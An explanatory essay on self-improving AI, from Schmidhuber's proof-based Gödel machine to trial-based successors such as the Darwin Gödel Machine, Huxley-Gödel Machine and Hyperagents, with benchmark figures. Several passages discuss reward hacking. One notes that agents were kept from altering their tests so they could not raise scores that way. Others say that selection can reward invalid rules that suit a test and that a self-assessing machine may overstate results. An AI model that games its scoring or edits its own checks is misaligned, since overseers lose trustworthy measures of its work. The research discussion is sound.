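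These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, so they cannot insert an invalid line. Most are routine, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule to earlier lines. One unusual instruction adds a theorem stating the current contents of part of the memory, for example "cells 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555". The machine can therefore get facts about itself by reading its memory as well as by deduction. But some parts of memory, such as the record of which instruction is running, change when a program tries to read them.

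The searcher also writes a candidate program that would rewrite the machine. It then looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the machine's expected utility. If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its present program, which continues the search. If it finds a proof before time t, it waits until t and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite anything in the software, including the searcher and the list of inference rules.

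### Why the first provable rewrite counts as the best

The right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the possibility of finding a better improvement later, so it is not hasty to take the first provable one.

Suppose a machine earns 10 points an hour, has 100 hours left, and has found a program that earns 12. If it carries on, it will find one that earns 15 after another five hours, so carrying on is worth 5 × 10 + 95 × 15 = 1,475 points. If the 12-point program does no searching, switching to it is worth 1,200 points, and the target theorem is false. If the new program keeps the searcher and finds the 15-point program just as soon, switching is worth 5 × 12 + 95 × 15 = 1,485 points, and the theorem is true.

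The machine may not need to know about the 15-point program to prove this. Schmidhuber points out that a proof only has to establish which side is greater, not the value of either. His example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Over a long life, the gain may easily outweigh the brief time needed to make the change.

Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal. The claim is relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher. It means that switching now is better than waiting for this searcher to find something else. A far better program may exist that the searcher would not reach in the machine's lifetime.

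The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough, because a consistent system could still prove a false target theorem and lead the machine to make a harmful change.

The comparison covers everything that would follow from the switch, including later rewrites by the new program, so the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise its changes, or a third to supervise the second. The machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better by the standards of the current one, so it has no reason to adopt a function that awards enormous utility for nothing.

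Some permitted rewrites are drastic. A machine that will run for 100 years might use ten of them to build faster hardware. If all its reward came from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it might delete its proof searcher to save time.

### What the machine cannot prove

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove to be one within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it will never find such a proof. He replies that people would be no better off, because they could not prove the improvement either. But people often adopt a change without proof because it has worked in trials, so the limit affects them less.

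Rewriting the searcher raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the candidate contains a faster searcher that uses the same axioms. To show that the new searcher's later changes would be improvements, the machine would have to prove that any target theorem the new searcher proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out such a general proof, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle as the agents in their model. The machine could approve a searcher with weaker axioms, but its axioms would then get weaker with each rewrite.

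Schmidhuber answered the worry that later changes might be destructive by arguing that the machine makes its first change only after proving it useful, taking into account all the changes that will follow. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, the machine usually cannot produce that proof.

Keeping the old searcher does not solve the problem. The target theorem compares a rewrite with carrying on as before, and the machine cannot prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the present searcher could prove anything, and might happen to adopt the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a given rewrite would do better than carrying on as before, even when the rewrite is an ordinary improvement.

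This argument does not rule out every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns the most by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program would first spend a long time on preparations. No later version, sound or unsound, could make up for the lost presses. The machine can therefore prove that it should start pressing now without relying on anything a later version might prove. A better method of reasoning is harder to approve, because much of its value lies in discoveries not yet made, and the machine has no similar upper limit on what it would achieve by waiting.

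### Trial in place of proof

*Gödel Machines* led to no practical system for two decades. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the first feasible versions appeared when language-model agents became capable enough. The best-known of those versions dropped the requirement for proof.

Schmidhuber had used trials in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a program change itself freely, but at intervals it undid any changes that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. He thought proof was more powerful, partly because his machine has only one life, and testing how well a program performs over a whole life would use it up. Trials suit coding better, because researchers can give the same task to any number of programs and discard the failures.

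Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-modifying coding agent that relies on such trials. They argue that most changes to an agent can't in practice be proven beneficial, because their effect depends on the language model inside it. For example, an extra tool for running tests might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

Their first agent was a short program that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. The system then repeated four steps:

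1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model read the records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

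After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes were practical. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These improvements carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both agents, the original scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%.

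Self-modification and the archive both helped the system improve. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them before they could lead to it.

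Selection by trial can also exaggerate progress, because part of the winner's score may come from luck or from features that suit only the tasks used for selection. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full set. That was still more than twice the original score.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that agents that solve more coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the score the system used to choose parents with the best score that any of an agent's descendants reached. On a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

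Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure they use, clade-metaproductivity, is the expected quality of the clade's best member when the search ends. They estimate it by pooling the test results of the whole clade.

Suppose agent A passes 5 tests out of 10, and its two children pass 4 and 3. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8. A has the better score, but B's clade (B and its children) has passed 18 tests out of 30, while A's has passed only 12. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to modify B again than A. After Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have made the prediction circular, estimates of this kind had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best scores on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot.

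They also prove a theorem that links the measure to the original design. Anyone who knew the exact clade-metaproductivity of each agent could accept or reject changes just as a Gödel machine would. The theorem assumes that:

- only the final agent's score matters
- tests are repeatable
- proofs cost nothing
- each change uses up one unit of a fixed budget

These assumptions remove the single life and the computation spent searching for proofs, which caused much of the difficulty in Schmidhuber's problem. They also treat the Gödel machine as an ideal judge of changes, so the theorem does not address the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Exact values would depend on how the rest of the search was likely to go, which nobody knows in advance. The pooled average is only an estimate, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover decisions based on it.

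Starting from the same agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, partly because the newer system runs changes and tests in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of a related set of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent using the same model.

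### Changing the part that makes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for reading an agent's records and proposing an improvement. These instructions were about coding, and the agents could not alter them. A second program could revise them, but then something would have to revise the second program.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this regress by putting a task-solver and a modifier in one editable program, called a hyperagent. The task-solver does the task, and the modifier rewrites the program, including its own code. The modifier's first instruction was little more than to change any part of the code.

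Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, without any instructions specific to coding. Zhang and colleagues then had them work on two other tasks together. In paper review, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for certain movements, and the robot learns from those rewards. The agents practised making the robot walk forwards, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

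The table gives median results from five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen.

| System | Paper review (accuracy) | Robot training (score) |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents after 100 rounds | 71% | 0.372 |
| Same, but the first modifier makes every change | 0% | 0.213 |
| Same, but with no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by people | 59% | 0.348 |
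| Existing solution designed by people | 63% | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review make the progress look larger than it was. The first hyperagent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, even though its language model could have made some judgement about the papers. An agent that accepted nearly every paper would have been right about half the time. Much of the rise to 71% came from learning to answer in a format the scoring program could read.

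The robot results are more informative. The robot almost always learned to jump with the hyperagents' formulas, but often learned only to stand tall with those from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions. On both tasks, though, the overall difference between these two systems could be due to chance. The experiment shows that hyperagents can do about as well as a system people have adapted to the task, without anyone adapting them.

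Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the modifier itself had improved. They took hyperagents that had evolved on the two tasks above and gave them the new task of assigning one of four grades to solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the modifier, had it produce new versions of the task-solver for 50 rounds, and measured how much more accurate the best version was than the first.

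The median gain was zero with the original modifier and 63 percentage points with evolved hyperagents. Transferring only the evolved modifier gave 62 points, while transferring only the evolved task-solver gave 10. The modifier had therefore learned something about making improvements that was useful in a new subject. Its additions included a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory for notes on what had worked.

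These task-solvers also started at zero because their answers were badly formatted, so some of the 63 points came from fixing the format. In a longer test, hyperagents could change everything for 200 rounds. Those that started from evolved versions reached 64%, compared with 61% for those that started from scratch, a difference that could be chance. The transferred skill clearly sped up early progress, but there is little evidence that it improved the final result. Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

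The hyperagents could not change:

- the underlying language model
- the tasks and the way the system scored them
- the number of rounds
- the rule for choosing parents, in the main experiments

Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety and partly to stop agents from raising their scores by changing the test.

In a further experiment, agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of UCB, the exploration method that Gemma could calculate in the bandit game but usually did not follow. Here the computer applied the formula automatically, so the agents did not have to follow it themselves. Average scores on paper review and robot training were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with a rule designed by people, though these differences could again be due to chance.

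### Scores in place of a theory

None of these systems uses a general theory of reasoning or needs to prove that its own reasoning is sound. They avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem because the evidence for a change comes from a test outside the agent. The agent does not need an explanation of why a change helped.

They do need a score, and the score determines what counts as an improvement, so an invalid rule that suits the test can count as one. Suppose a test consists of 100 puzzles that give "A implies B" and B, and ask whether A is true. If A happens to be true in 80 of them, an agent that applies modus ponens backwards and concludes A every time will score 80%. An agent that correctly answers that A does not follow will score zero. Selection would favour the first agent, and its rule would then cause errors in any task that required a proof.

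The paper-review task has a similar limitation. The hyperagents learned to predict conference reviewers' decisions, including any biases in them, rather than whether the papers were good.

The agents also changed only the program around a language model, so any flaws in the model's own inference remained. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems could rewrite the code that trains the model. They left this out because training takes so much computing and would have complicated the experiment.

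Even with a way to measure success, a better training method could still be hard to find. A machine that relied on its own account of an experiment might also overstate the result and keep a change that barely helped, which is a good reason to keep the scoring separate from the machine.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents will not keep improving across many subjects unless they learn about their own learning. They compare this to an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has good endurance but poor agility, chooses her training accordingly, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping. In their terms, she plans her learning and evaluates the results using knowledge of her abilities, the task and ways to learn.

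In most self-improving systems, people do much of this work in advance by designing a fixed procedure. Liu and van der Schaar expect such procedures to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows them. For example, an agent that learns from answers it has checked itself will make less progress once its ability to produce answers exceeds its ability to check them. They cite Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It chose its own goals and outperformed versions of itself that followed an expert-designed plan, although its method for learning each skill stayed the same.

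The results from *Hyperagents* partly support this argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions worked for coding and mostly failed elsewhere. But it did about as well as hyperagents after people rewrote those instructions, so a fixed procedure can still work if someone revises it for each new subject.

Hyperagents also acquired some of the knowledge that Liu and van der Schaar describe. In one run on paper review, a hyperagent noted that version 55 had been the most accurate but too harsh, and that version 66 had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. It then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. This knowledge of its own learning covered one task and a few dozen versions. The hyperagent could acquire it only because a scoring program that it could not change had measured each version's accuracy.
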